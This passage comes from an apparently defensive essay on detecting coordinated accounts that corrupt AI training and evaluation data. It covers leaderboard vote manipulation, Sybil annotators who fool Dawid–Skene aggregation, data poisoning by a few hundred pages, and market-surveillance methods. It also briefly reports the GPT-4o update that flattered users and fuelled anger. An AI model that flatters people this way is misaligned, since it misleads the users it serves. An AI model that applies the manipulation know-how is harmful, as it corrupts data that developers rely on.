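The evidence is much weaker for anonymous arena votes. Most visitors vote so rarely that they probably leave only one or two IP addresses, too few to show the kind of overlap that Metwally and colleagues measured. Two visitors with the same address may live together, and one operator can obtain hundreds of thousands of addresses, as happened with Methbot. An arena could still use a penalty box to ignore votes from browsers recently involved in suspicious activity, although people can delete the cookies that identify their browsers. Requiring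 a login would provide more evidence for linking accounts but might drive some voters away.

Public datasets without voter identities give researchers almost nothing to use to link accounts. Before releasing the data, the collector could check for linked accounts and give those in each group the same random number. Outside researchers could then test how much each group affected the result without seeing anyone's address or device. Web pages can sometimes be linked even when their authors are anonymous, because their sites may share servers or advertising accounts.

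### The privacy cost

Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior staff. The same kind of metadata could identify ordinary users, whose conversations may cover their health or politics. In an update to its standard, the Media Rating Council (2024) lists privacy as a key issue for all digital vendors.

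Metwally and colleagues thought that using IP addresses and cookies protected privacy fairly well, partly because people can delete their cookies. But deleting cookies makes a detector less effective, which gives companies a reason to collect identifiers that are harder to delete. Keeping data for a shorter time also protects users, but it makes later investigations harder. DoubleVerify couldn't check ten of Adalytics' examples because the data hadn't been kept long enough.

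A developer can reduce the risk by replacing each identifier with a code computed using a secret key, comparing the codes, and passing only group numbers to the people who train the model. IPv4 addresses are still common and have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so without a secret key, anyone who obtained the codes could compute the code for every possible address and find the matches. Employees with the key could still do this, so the developer should restrict access to it and delete the codes after the check.

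## Asking who gains: methods from market surveillance

Shared devices and payments can show that accounts are connected, but not what their owner wants. Financial exchanges and regulators also look at who benefits, because one person can manipulate a market by trading through several accounts.

The basic case is a wash trade, which US law prohibits. Someone trades with themselves or an accomplice to make an asset look popular. Suppose one owner controls accounts A, B and C. A sells 100 shares to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A. The exchange reports 300 shares of trading, but the owner's holdings haven't changed.

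### Loops and clusters

If an investigator draws each account as a point and each trade as a link, these three trades form a closed loop. Some detectors search for such loops, but they may miss one if an outsider happens to buy the shares partway round and breaks it.

Palshikar and Apte, in *Collusion set detection using graph clustering*, look for a looser pattern, a group of traders who deal heavily with each other and much less with anyone else. They adapt two existing graph clustering algorithms, add one of their own, and combine the results using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for adding up partial evidence. If two algorithms support a group with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and there is no evidence against it, the combined support is 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. This formula assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but algorithms that analyse the same trades will often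 make the same mistakes, so 0.8 is probably too high. Palshikar and Apte tested their approach on simulations, which can't show how often it would flag innocent traders in a real market.

Timing is another clue. Traders on an exchange usually can't choose whom they trade with, so someone who wants their two accounts to trade with each other has to place matching orders in quick succession, before another trader fills one of them. Sarswat, Abraham and Ghosh (2015), in *Identifying collusion groups using spectral clustering*, studied stocks that few people trade, where colluders can place orders at agreed prices, quantities and times. They built a graph linking traders by measures such as the volume, number of trades and price changes between them, and divided it into groups.

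### Wash trading on Polymarket

The largest recent test of these ideas comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if a particular event happens. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 67.7 million trades by 1.33 million cryptocurrency wallets. Polymarket didn't check identities or charge fees, so one person could cheaply trade through thousands of wallets.

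Each wallet starts with a score x₀ between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it got rid of nearly everything it had bought. Honest traders do this too, so the method also considers whom they trade with. It repeatedly updates each score until the scores stop changing:

x = ½ × (x₀ + average score of the wallet's trading partners),

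where partners count in proportion to the volume traded. An honest day trader with x₀ = 1 whose partners average 0.5 ends up with 0.75. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other end up with 1. If those two wallets do 5% of their trading with outsiders who average 0.4, they still score 0.97, so an interrupted loop makes little difference.

The method flags a trade if both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets separately for each market between 0.8 and 0.99. It flagged 24.2% of shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025, and the weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024. For 14% of wallets, flagged trades made up more than half their volume. An older method that searches for closed loops found only about a quarter of the volume that the new one flagged.

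Nobody knows which trades were wash trades, so these are estimates, though some of the supporting evidence is good. The scores don't use trading speed, but 44% of high-scoring wallets that closed positions typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones. Sirolly and colleagues also identified 18 clusters of suspicious wallets from money transfers, similar names and trading patterns. In 15 of these, the method flagged at least 86% of the trading between members. It missed one cluster of 1,816 wallets entirely, because the wallet at its centre never fully closed its position while trading with the others. These detection rates are probably too high in general, because the researchers found some clusters by looking for wallets that traded mostly with each other, and the scores measure the same pattern.

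The method flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all about the 2024 US presidential election. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that about a third of the trading on the presidential market was wash trading. But the method also flags no trades when it can't cleanly separate suspicious wallets from the rest of a market, so a result of zero doesn't mean the market was clean.

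### Following the money

One cluster shows why investigators need to add up profits across accounts. Its 514 wallets each gained or lost an average of about $17,000, so individually they looked like lucky and unlucky gamblers. But their combined profit was $1,347 on $109 million of trading, because nearly every gain was another member's loss.

In another network, Sirolly and colleagues traced the money for 1,028 trading wallets back to a single wallet, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The network traded $407 million and lost $511.

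If wash trading loses money, the account owners must expect to gain in some other way. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that they hoped Polymarket would launch its own cryptocurrency and give free tokens to active users. That reward would not appear in anyone's trading profits, so an investigator who looked only at the trades would find no motive. An arena has the same problem, because a developer whose model rises in the rankings may gain publicity or investment, and someone who bets on the rankings collects the winnings on a different website.

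Trade graphs are of limited use for AI training signals, because arena voters and annotators don't trade with each other. They would be more useful where accounts rate each other's contributions, as on Reddit, whose upvotes and downvotes have been used as preference data. A ring of accounts that mostly upvote each other would stand out, but the regulars of a small forum might too.

### Estimating how much activity is fake

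Investigators can also estimate how much of a market's activity is fake without identifying any accounts. Cong, Li and colleagues did this for 29 cryptocurrency exchanges in *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021). People like to trade round amounts, but programs that generate fake trades often don't. They used exchanges licensed in New York to work out how many unrounded trades to expect for each round one, and counted any excess on other exchanges as fake. For example, if licensed exchanges have three unrounded trades for each round one, an exchange with 100 round trades and 900 unrounded ones has 600 too many, so the method would estimate that 60% of its trades are fake.

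Estimated fake trading averaged 77.5% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. These exchanges had a strong motive to inflate their volume, because websites ranked them by it, and faking 70% of it moved an exchange up 46 places. Two other tests, of the first digits of trade sizes and the frequency of very large trades, also found anomalies only on unregulated exchanges. The 77.5% figure depends on honest customers rounding their trade sizes about as often on regulated and unregulated exchanges. An exchange that attracted many legitimate trading programs would look more fraudulent than it was.

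An arena could make a similar estimate by comparing anonymous votes with a benchmark of votes from logged-in users with long histories. It would have to compare voters who use the same language and similar prompts, since honest groups of voters can disagree.

### One customer number across every market

US regulators can follow one customer across different companies, which no AI developer can do. They use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for US stocks and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the exchanges in 2012 to create it, and they reported that it was fully working in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), no other source gives regulators order-level information across markets.

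The database gives each customer a number without storing their Social Security number. The customer's broker first converts the Social Security number into a code. A separate part of the system then converts that code into the customer's number, which the broker never sees. Each person has the same number at every broker, so regulators can see all of that person's orders together.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) ended the requirement to report names, addresses and birth years to the database. A regulator who wants to know who is behind a number must now ask the broker. Regulators have collected records from brokers this way for decades, originally on forms called "blue sheets".

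This system finds accounts with the same owner, but it would miss two friends who secretly agree to trade with each other, because each has a different number. Sirolly and colleagues point out that such collusion is hard to identify even on exchanges that verify their customers.

The audit trail is also expensive and controversial. The exchanges originally budgeted over $248 million for 2025, whereas the SEC had estimated in 2016 that it would cost $55.8 million a year. Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reports that one industry group called the audit trail an "Orwellian registry" and wants the SEC to abolish the customer numbers. In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same trade data, according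 to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

AI companies have nothing comparable. One person could vote on Arena, rate answers in ChatGPT and Claude, and bet on Polymarket, and each company would see only its own part. The companies could compare coded email addresses, but a second email address is much easier to get than a second Social Security number. They also can't force a bank or a prediction market to hand over its records, so they would have to ask for help, go to court or persuade a regulator to investigate.

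### Bets on arena rankings

People can bet on which company's model will lead an arena's ranking on a given date. This gives someone with no connection to any AI company a reason to influence the votes.

In March 2025, a Reddit user claimed to have manipulated the arena's votes and made money from it. The post is gone, but the discussion below it survives. One commenter put the profit at $15,000 from two markets, and another at $10,000. In the parts of its reply that commenters quoted, the arena team said that a Python script wouldn't be enough, that an attacker might not notice the arena filtering out their votes, and that it would release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. One commenter pointed out that none of this establishes what happened to this user's votes.

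Almost all of the claim is therefore unconfirmed. It isn't clear whether the arena counted the votes, whether the votes changed the ranking, how many accounts the user had or how much money the user made. Even proof of a winning bet wouldn't show that the votes changed the ranking, because the favoured model might have led anyway. But the claim isn't far-fetched, since *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the arena had no defences.

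There is better evidence of manipulation at RoboArena, which ranks AI models that control robots. Evaluators at seven academic institutions compared pairs of models on real robots without knowing which was which (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025). In June 2026, Pertsch, writing for the maintainers, reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" (*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*).

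*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to evaluate models but often didn't finish the comparisons they were assigned. It mentions no duplicate accounts, so this doesn't appear to be a case of one operator with many accounts. Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking if evaluators abandon the ones that are going badly for a model they favour. If a model would have won 50 of 100 comparisons and evaluators abandon 20 of its losses, its record becomes 50 wins out of 80, or 62.5%. RoboArena now marks models with few results.

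### Testing for a sudden jump

An arena can look for suspicious voting around a bet's deadline without knowing who placed the bet. Suppose a model's past results predict 500 wins in its next 1,000 votes, but it gets 560. About 120 fake votes among the 1,000 would be enough to cause this. If the votes are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8, so

z = (560 − 500) / 15.8 = 3.8.

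The probability of a result at least this high by chance is about 1 in 13,500. But an arena that ran this test on 300 models every day for a year would run 109,500 tests, and about eight would produce a result this high by chance.

The arena can reduce this problem by deciding in advance when to test. If bets settle once a month and the arena tests ten leading models on the last two days before each deadline, it runs only 240 tests a year. It should then expect about 0.02 results this high by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm during the year at about 5%, the arena would need a threshold of 578 wins for the full search and 556 for the limited one. The 560 wins would therefore trigger an investigation only in the limited search.

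Product launches are also worth watching, since a developer gains most from a high rank when it is seeking publicity. But a launch also attracts curious visitors and fans, so honest voting may change too. Honest voting is less likely to change near the deadline for a bet, because ordinary voters have less reason to care about it.

Real votes also vary more than the formula assumes, because some people vote many times and the mix of languages and prompts changes from day to day. If the variance were twice as large, z would fall to 2.7. The full search would then produce about 400 such results a year by chance, and the limited search about one. An arena should measure how much each model's results vary on ordinary days and base its threshold on that variation.

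Most models would also get far fewer votes than in this example. An arena would need 150,000 battles a day to give each of 300 models 1,000 votes a day. At that rate, Arena would have collected its 5 million votes in about a month. With only 100 votes, a model would need 69 wins instead of the expected 50 to reach the same z.

The test works best when an operator adds votes quickly. Suppose an operator adds about 145 votes, which could lift an established model one place near the top of Arena's ranking. If those votes all arrive among 1,000 in one day, z is about 4.6. If they arrive among 10,000 votes over ten days, z is only about 1.4, and the test would miss them.

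### Why a gain is not proof

Somebody gains whenever a ranking changes, so a single gain is weak evidence of manipulation. If 1,000 people bet on the model that took the lead, most or all of them had nothing to do with the votes. Repeated wins are better evidence, but they also happen by chance. If each of the 1,000 had an even chance of winning each bet, about 31 would win five in a row.

Others may win because they have inside information. An employee who knows that a strong model is about to launch could profit without influencing any votes. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that prediction markets caught several people trading on inside information in 2026, including a soldier who had bet on a military operation.

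The developer of a model that rises is an obvious suspect too, but a bettor or a fan could have cast the votes without the developer's knowledge. A rival could even cast clearly fake votes for the model, hoping the arena would punish its developer. An arena therefore shouldn't penalise the developer on this evidence alone.

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a man published made-up election polls, and many people suspected he was trying to profit on prediction markets. Kalshi, a prediction market that verifies its customers' identities, checked his account and found no bets on the races in his polls, according to two people who knew about his trades. A Polymarket employee said he didn't appear to have an account there, but that is weaker evidence because Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously. An arena would face the same difficulty if it suspected a bettor.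 Polymarket's trades are public, so the arena could see which wallets had won, but it couldn't tell whether their owners had voted in the arena.

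## Hidden groups among paid annotators and product users

A company that pays annotators decides which questions each one answers, so it can run tests that an arena or a review site can't. It can plant questions whose answers it already knows, repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, and ask several people the same thing. These checks work fairly well against careless people who act alone, but several accounts run by one person or group can pass some of them and corrupt the results of others.

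### Standard quality checks

A known-answer question, often called a golden question, looks like any other question to the annotator. A few of them reveal little about one person's reliability. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, someone who is right 70% of the time has a 35% chance of failing, and someone who tosses a coin has a 17% chance of passing. Repeating a question catches people who click at random, but a script that always gives the same answer will pass.

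The Dawid–Skene model, from the late 1970s, estimates each annotator's accuracy even if the company knows none of the answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the model to label videos of people, describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Estimate the correct answer to each question from everyone's answers.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these estimates to get the annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the correct answers again, taking the error rates into account.
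4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In the simplest case, each question has two possible answers and an annotator is right with probability p whichever answer is correct. The annotator's vote then gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time and zero for someone who guesses at random. It is negative for someone who is usually wrong, so that person's vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

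The Dawid–Skene model works well when bad annotators act separately. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation in which two of twelve annotators were wrong more often than right. With five answers per item, the model recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote.

However, the model assumes that annotators make their errors independently. For M annotators and a true answer y, it calculates

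P(all votes | y) = P(vote 1 | y) × P(vote 2 | y) × … × P(vote M | y).

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) justifies this kind of independence assumption by arguing that crowd workers generally don't know or influence each other, but that reasoning doesn't apply when one person controls several accounts.

### How copies come to look reliable

Two honest annotators who are each right on 70% of two-choice questions agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Three accounts that copy one operator's answers always agree, and the Dawid–Skene loop treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

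Suppose five of these honest annotators and three copies answer every question, and the copies' shared answer is right half the time. The loop starts from the majority answer, with ties broken at random. The copies match it 82% of the time, because they need only two honest votes to win, while each honest annotator matches it 64% of the time. Each copy therefore gets a weight of about 1.5 and each honest annotator about 0.6. The three copies together outweigh the five honest annotators, so the model accepts the copies' answer to every question. It then rates the copies as 100% accurate and the honest annotators as 50% accurate, and the ratings and labels stop changing. Half the final labels are wrong, whereas a majority vote among the honest annotators alone would have got 84% right.

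Adding honest annotators helps only slowly. Given enough questions, the right explanation fits the data better than the wrong one only once there are at least 25 honest annotators against the three copies, because the model can represent the copies' perfect agreement only as perfect accuracy. With fewer, the loop may still find the right explanation, since it starts from the majority vote and stops at the first stable result.

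A majority vote has the same weakness when copies dominate a question. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, give an example with two honest workers and three Sybil accounts. One honest worker answers six questions correctly, but the majority vote accepts only two of those answers. It accepts all six answers from one of the Sybil accounts, of which two are correct. (The paper's text says one, but its table of answers shows two.)

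Measuring each annotator's accuracy correctly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose golden questions show that three copies are each right 75% of the time and two honest annotators are each right 80% of the time. The copies choose answer A and the honest annotators choose B. A model that assumes independence multiplies the annotators' odds of being right, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 for A against 4 × 4 = 16 for B, so it selects A. But the copies are one opinion with odds of 3, so the correct odds are 16 to 3 in favour of B. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three annotators in which this kind of error leads the model to assign the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

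The proposed solution adds a term for each pair of annotators, so the model can learn to discount votes that usually come together. It beat the Dawid–Skene model on three real tasks, where the annotators were six AI models. A workforce of 143 people, as in Anthropic HH, has 10,153 pairs, and many of those pairs may never answer the same question. The method is therefore better suited to small panels.

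### Clustering annotators and testing the clusters

Yuan and colleagues look for the copies directly. They score each pair of workers by

similarity = R × (agreements − disagreements) / shared questions,

where R is a reliability factor that rises from 0.13 for one shared question to 0.37 for three and nearly 1 for twenty. This prevents one lucky match from linking two strangers. The method repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until the remaining groups are no more alike than honest and Sybil workers should be. It then checks each group's majority answers to golden questions and labels a group as Sybil if too many are wrong. This needs fewer golden questions than testing each account separately, because the whole group's answers count towards one result.

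In one simulation, 60 of 100 workers were Sybil accounts that usually gave the same random answer, and the honest workers were right 85% of the time. When questions had two possible answers, precision was 84% and recall was 83%, so the method wrongly flagged about 24% of the honest workers. With the same error rates but only 5% Sybil accounts, precision would drop to about 16%. Yuan and colleagues found that precision did fall when there were few Sybil accounts, because small groups are hard to cluster.

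Preference data usually consists of two-choice questions, which are a problem because honest people and copies often agree by chance. In the simulation, two honest workers with many shared questions would have an average similarity of 0.49, far above the merging threshold of about 0.1. If honest workers were right only 70% of the time, their average similarity would fall to 0.16, and the method could easily split them into several groups.

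Yuan and colleagues also caught a real operator on ChinaCrowds, a Chinese crowdsourcing site. Seven of the twelve workers on one task were Sybil accounts. After 300 answers, ten workers had appeared, and the method put seven of them in a Sybil group. Six of those seven shared a bank account, and the other was innocent. This is good evidence that such operators exist, and the shared bank account confirms the result independently of the answers. But it is only one case, and most of the workers in it were fake.

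The method also assumes that the copies do poor work. That assumption fits someone who wants to collect several wages for one person's work, but a person trying to influence a model could answer most questions honestly and lie only about one company or topic. Such accounts would pass the golden questions. But if an attack needs 3% of the preference data, as in one of the poisoning experiments described earlier, accounts that lie on a tenth of their questions would have to supply 30% of the data.

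An operator may also recognise golden questions and answer them carefully. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method that disguises the questions and assigns them strategically. The method gives each worker a Sybil score and uses the scores to decide who gets golden questions, according to *RCTD* (Jin, Gong and colleagues, 2024).

Jin and colleagues rely on a worker's past approval rate, which the annotation site already has. They stop a worker's weight from rising far above what that record supports, and they give a short record less credit than a long one with the same approval rate. This makes new fake accounts less useful, but an operator could get around the limit by buying an established account.

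### Mistakes in common

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two good annotators agree most of the time anyway. If a company has 100 questions with trusted answers, two independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time should both be wrong on about nine of them. If one copies the other, both will be wrong on about 30. In a workforce of 143 independent annotators, the chance that any pair would share 30 mistakes is below one in a thousand.

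That calculation assumes all questions are equally hard. If everyone is right on 95% of the easy half and 45% of the hard half, their overall accuracy is still 70%, but independent pairs share about 15 mistakes instead of nine. The company should therefore compare each pair with other pairs who answered the same questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turn shared mistakes into an effective number of independent judges:

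effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three perfect copies have ρ = 1 and count as one judge. Ten AI models and prompt styles that Hossain and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5.

Their results also show why shared mistakes don't prove shared control. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlations among leading models. Ten annotators who secretly asked chatbots for their answers could therefore look like one operator, even if they had never met.

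Working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could shift the preferences of everyone on a project in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have no measurements yet. Shared training or instructions seem at least as likely to lead annotators to make the same errors, so a company should compare suspected annotators with colleagues on the same project.

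Once the company suspects certain accounts, it can give them the same questions. Two honest annotators who agree 58% of the time have about a 1 in 54,000 chance of agreeing on 20 questions in a row. If the questions are easy enough that each annotator is right 95% of the time, the chance rises to 14%, so the questions should be ones that honest people find difficult. An operator can make the accounts harder to detect by changing some answers. If each account departs from the shared answer a tenth of the time, a pair agrees on about 16 of 20 questions, and 3.5% of honest pairs would agree at least that often. Using about 100 questions would distinguish these pairs from honest ones much better.

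### What a small trusted set can guarantee

All these checks become harder if most annotators are dishonest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a manager can still find the best items by personally rating a few of them.

In their setting, a fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the manager wants the best fraction β of the items. Reliable raters make independent errors and roughly agree with the manager about which items are better. The others may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. With at least 99% probability, the method selects items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible selection, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many raters as items, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this requires

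- 1 / (βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater, and
- 1 / (βε²) ratings from the manager.

The number of ratings the manager needs to give stays the same however many raters and items there are. If items outnumber raters, the number each rater needs to give rises in proportion to the ratio of items to raters. The method works because the reliable raters form one large group with similar opinions. If they are a fifth of all raters, at most five separate groups of that size can exist, and the manager can rate a few items personally and compare those ratings with each group's. Most pairs of raters have no items in common, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern across the whole table of ratings.

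The manager's ratings are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could copy the reliable group's behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. Both groups would look equally consistent, so telling them apart would require an outside judgement.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice because it requires so many ratings from each rater. If half the raters are reliable and the manager wants to find the best half of the items to within 0.1, the formula requires 200 ratings from the manager and 160,000 from each rater. Contributors to Anthropic HH averaged under 2,400 conversations each. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number for raters could probably be lower, while the number for the manager is already close to the minimum. I take the result mainly as an argument for paying for a few hundred carefully judged examples.

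Trusted data can also reveal that a preference dataset has a problem, without showing who caused it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that a reward model's ordinary accuracy didn't reveal corrupted labels. Tests comparing several trained models detected corruption of 10% of the labels, and a test on a single model detected it reliably once 20% were corrupted. These tests require several models or a reference known to be clean, which developers usually don't have. They might also miss a targeted attack, since some of the poisoning experiments needed to poison only 1% to 5% of the data.

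### Annotation accounts for sale

Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content and kept investigating. The leading annotation companies told Business Insider that they ban account sales and have safeguards against them, but supposedly verified accounts remained on sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

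AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar market in European accounts. One advertisement showed the dashboard of an account at Outlier, which belongs to the annotation company Scale AI. Scale's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, so one compromised workforce could affect several developers.

Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that spam also flooded a Scale programme for training Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors, who were supposed to be experts, submitted gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. Many of the spammers still got paid.

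None of this shows that anyone tried to change a model's outputs, and the obvious motive for both buyers and spammers is wages. But an operator who wanted influence could buy accounts in the same market, and each would come with someone else's identity check and work history. In that case, shared devices and payment details may be better clues than the name on the account.

### Ratings from product users

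Most of these tests don't work on ratings inside a chatbot, because users rate answers to their own prompts and the company can't easily plant a question with a known answer in someone's private conversation.

User ratings still matter, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were one of several causes, so the episode is strong evidence that clicks reach training, but it doesn't show how many it would take to change a model.

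It also shows a limit of searching for coordinated accounts. If many unconnected people liked agreeable answers, there was no group to find. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That change was a response to honest users' habits, but it might also make manipulation harder, because an operator would have to keep accounts active for longer and would leave more evidence. No chatbot company appears to have published a defence aimed at organised clicking.

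One possible defence is to have paid annotators rate a sample of the same answers without seeing the users' ratings. Suppose the annotators agree with ordinary users 70% of the time but with a suspected group only 55% of the time. With 200 ratings from the group, that gap would be more than four standard deviations. However, strangers would have to read users' conversations, and a group with unusual but sincere tastes would also fail the test.

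### When there is no right answer

The main objection to all these methods is that many preference questions have no correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that traditional quality checks don't apply to preference data because annotators legitimately differ. One annotator may want a short answer and another a detailed one. In such cases, a golden question about which answer is better measures whether the annotator agrees with the person who wrote the question.

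Repeated questions compare people only with themselves, which seems to avoid this problem, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that ordinary annotators are often inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings for pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

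When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper also gives 13.2 points as the shift in the mean caused by filtering, but if the two halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

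The consistent annotators weren't necessarily better judges. Someone who uses the whole scale has many chances to be inconsistent that someone who rates every prompt 100 doesn't have. Part of the link between consistency and harsh ratings could therefore come from how the test works. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the filter improves a reward model. A developer who used the filter to remove suspected fake accounts could unintentionally make a model more cautious, and would probably keep any account run by a script.

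Checking whether accounts are independent is safer than checking whether their answers are right, but people with similar values can still look like copies of one another. If two annotators share a political outlook and agree on 80% of contested questions, they have about a 1% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. Among 5,000 such pairs, nearly 60 would agree on all 20.

A company could reduce this problem by testing for copies with questions that hardly anyone has a view on, such as a choice between two nearly identical greetings. If honest people choose more or less at random, two of them have about a one in a million chance of agreeing on all 20 such questions, whatever their politics. The company could discard the answers so that they don't affect the model's training. It would need to vary the order of the options and match their length, since many people may prefer the first or the longer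 one. Annotators who rely on the same chatbot could still look like copies. This test is my own suggestion, and someone would have to try it on real annotators first.

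## One author behind many web pages

A company can test the annotators it hires by choosing their questions and comparing their answers, but it can't test the people who wrote the web pages it collects. It has only the pages, their addresses and, if it kept the raw crawl, their code and server details. These are sometimes enough to show that many pages, or whole groups of sites, come from one operator.

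### Pages with the same wording

Corpus builders already search for copies. Many use MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s for the AltaVista search engine. It cuts each page into overlapping phrases of, say, five words. The overlap J between two pages is the number of phrases they share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them.

Nobody can compare billions of pages pair by pair, so MinHash reduces each page to a short list of numbers. A hash function turns every phrase into an effectively random number, and the page keeps only the smallest. Every phrase on the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the pages keep the same number only if they share that phrase. This happens with probability J. The builder repeats the process with r × b hash functions, sorts the results into b groups of r, and counts two pages as a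 match if all r numbers agree in at least one group:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

FineWeb, a large public corpus from the company Hugging Face, uses r = 8 and b = 14. With these settings, pairs of pages with J = 0.8 match 92% of the time, pairs with J = 0.5 match 5%, and paraphrases with J = 0.3 match about 0.1%.

Ordinary editing lowers J quickly, because each changed word breaks five phrases. If a newspaper changes ten scattered words of a 500-word agency report, 446 of the 496 five-word phrases remain, J is 0.82 and the two versions match 95% of the time. If it changes one word in ten, about half the phrases remain, J falls to 0.34 and the chance of a match is about 0.2%. A translation shares almost no phrases with the original.

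A match doesn't show coordination either, since hundreds of newspapers legitimately print the same agency report. It is better to compare whole sites and, as with shared devices, give extra weight to rare matches. If two sites share 300 articles that also appear on dozens of other sites, both probably subscribe to the same agency. If those articles appear nowhere else, the sites probably have a closer connection.

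Deduplication usually destroys this evidence. It is meant to save computing time and stop models memorising repeated text, so it keeps one copy and deletes the others. A dataset builder who saved a list of the matching sites before deleting the copies could search it for coordinated groups with little extra work.

Deduplication limits an operator who posts one page a thousand times, but not one who posts 250 pages with different wording, roughly the number that Souly and colleagues needed in their poisoning experiment. Some copies also survive deduplication. The FineWeb team found that removing duplicates across all 96 of its Common Crawl snapshots didn't improve its models, so it removed them only within each snapshot. A page that stayed online for years could appear in the dataset dozens of times.

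Like deduplication, quality filters were not designed to detect one author behind many pages. They check each page separately for problems such as repeated lines, the wrong language or a poor resemblance to educational text. An author can write 250 fluent propaganda articles that all pass these checks.

### Link farms

Search engines met operators with many sites long before AI developers did. A link farm is a group of sites that link to each other to look popular. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed a defence in 2004 called TrustRank, which starts from a small set of sites that people have checked and lets trust flow outwards through links:

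trust = α × (trust received through links) + (1 − α) × (starting trust)

Each site divides the trust it passes on equally among its links, and α is usually 0.85. If a site with a trust of 1 has ten links, each linked site receives 0.085. If those sites also have ten links each, the sites they link to each receive about 0.007. A thousand sites that link only to each other receive nothing. The researchers reported that fewer than 200 starting sites were enough to filter spam from a significant part of the web.

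A 2006 follow-up by Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues estimated how much of a site's popularity came from outside the trusted part of the web:

spam mass = (p − p′) / p

Here p is the site's PageRank, Google's original measure of popularity, and p′ is the part that comes from trusted sites. A site with a PageRank of 10, with 1 coming from trusted sites, has a spam mass of 0.9. Honest sites in a language with few trusted sites will also score highly, so a developer would need trusted sites in every language it collects.

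These methods are less useful for training data than for search. A link farm exists to raise a site's search ranking, whereas a page can enter a corpus with very few links. Links still help crawlers discover pages, and Common Crawl favours well-connected sites when choosing what to collect, so an operator may have some reason to build them. But neither method would detect an operator with a few dozen sites that don't link to each other.

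### How VIGINUM mapped the Pravda network

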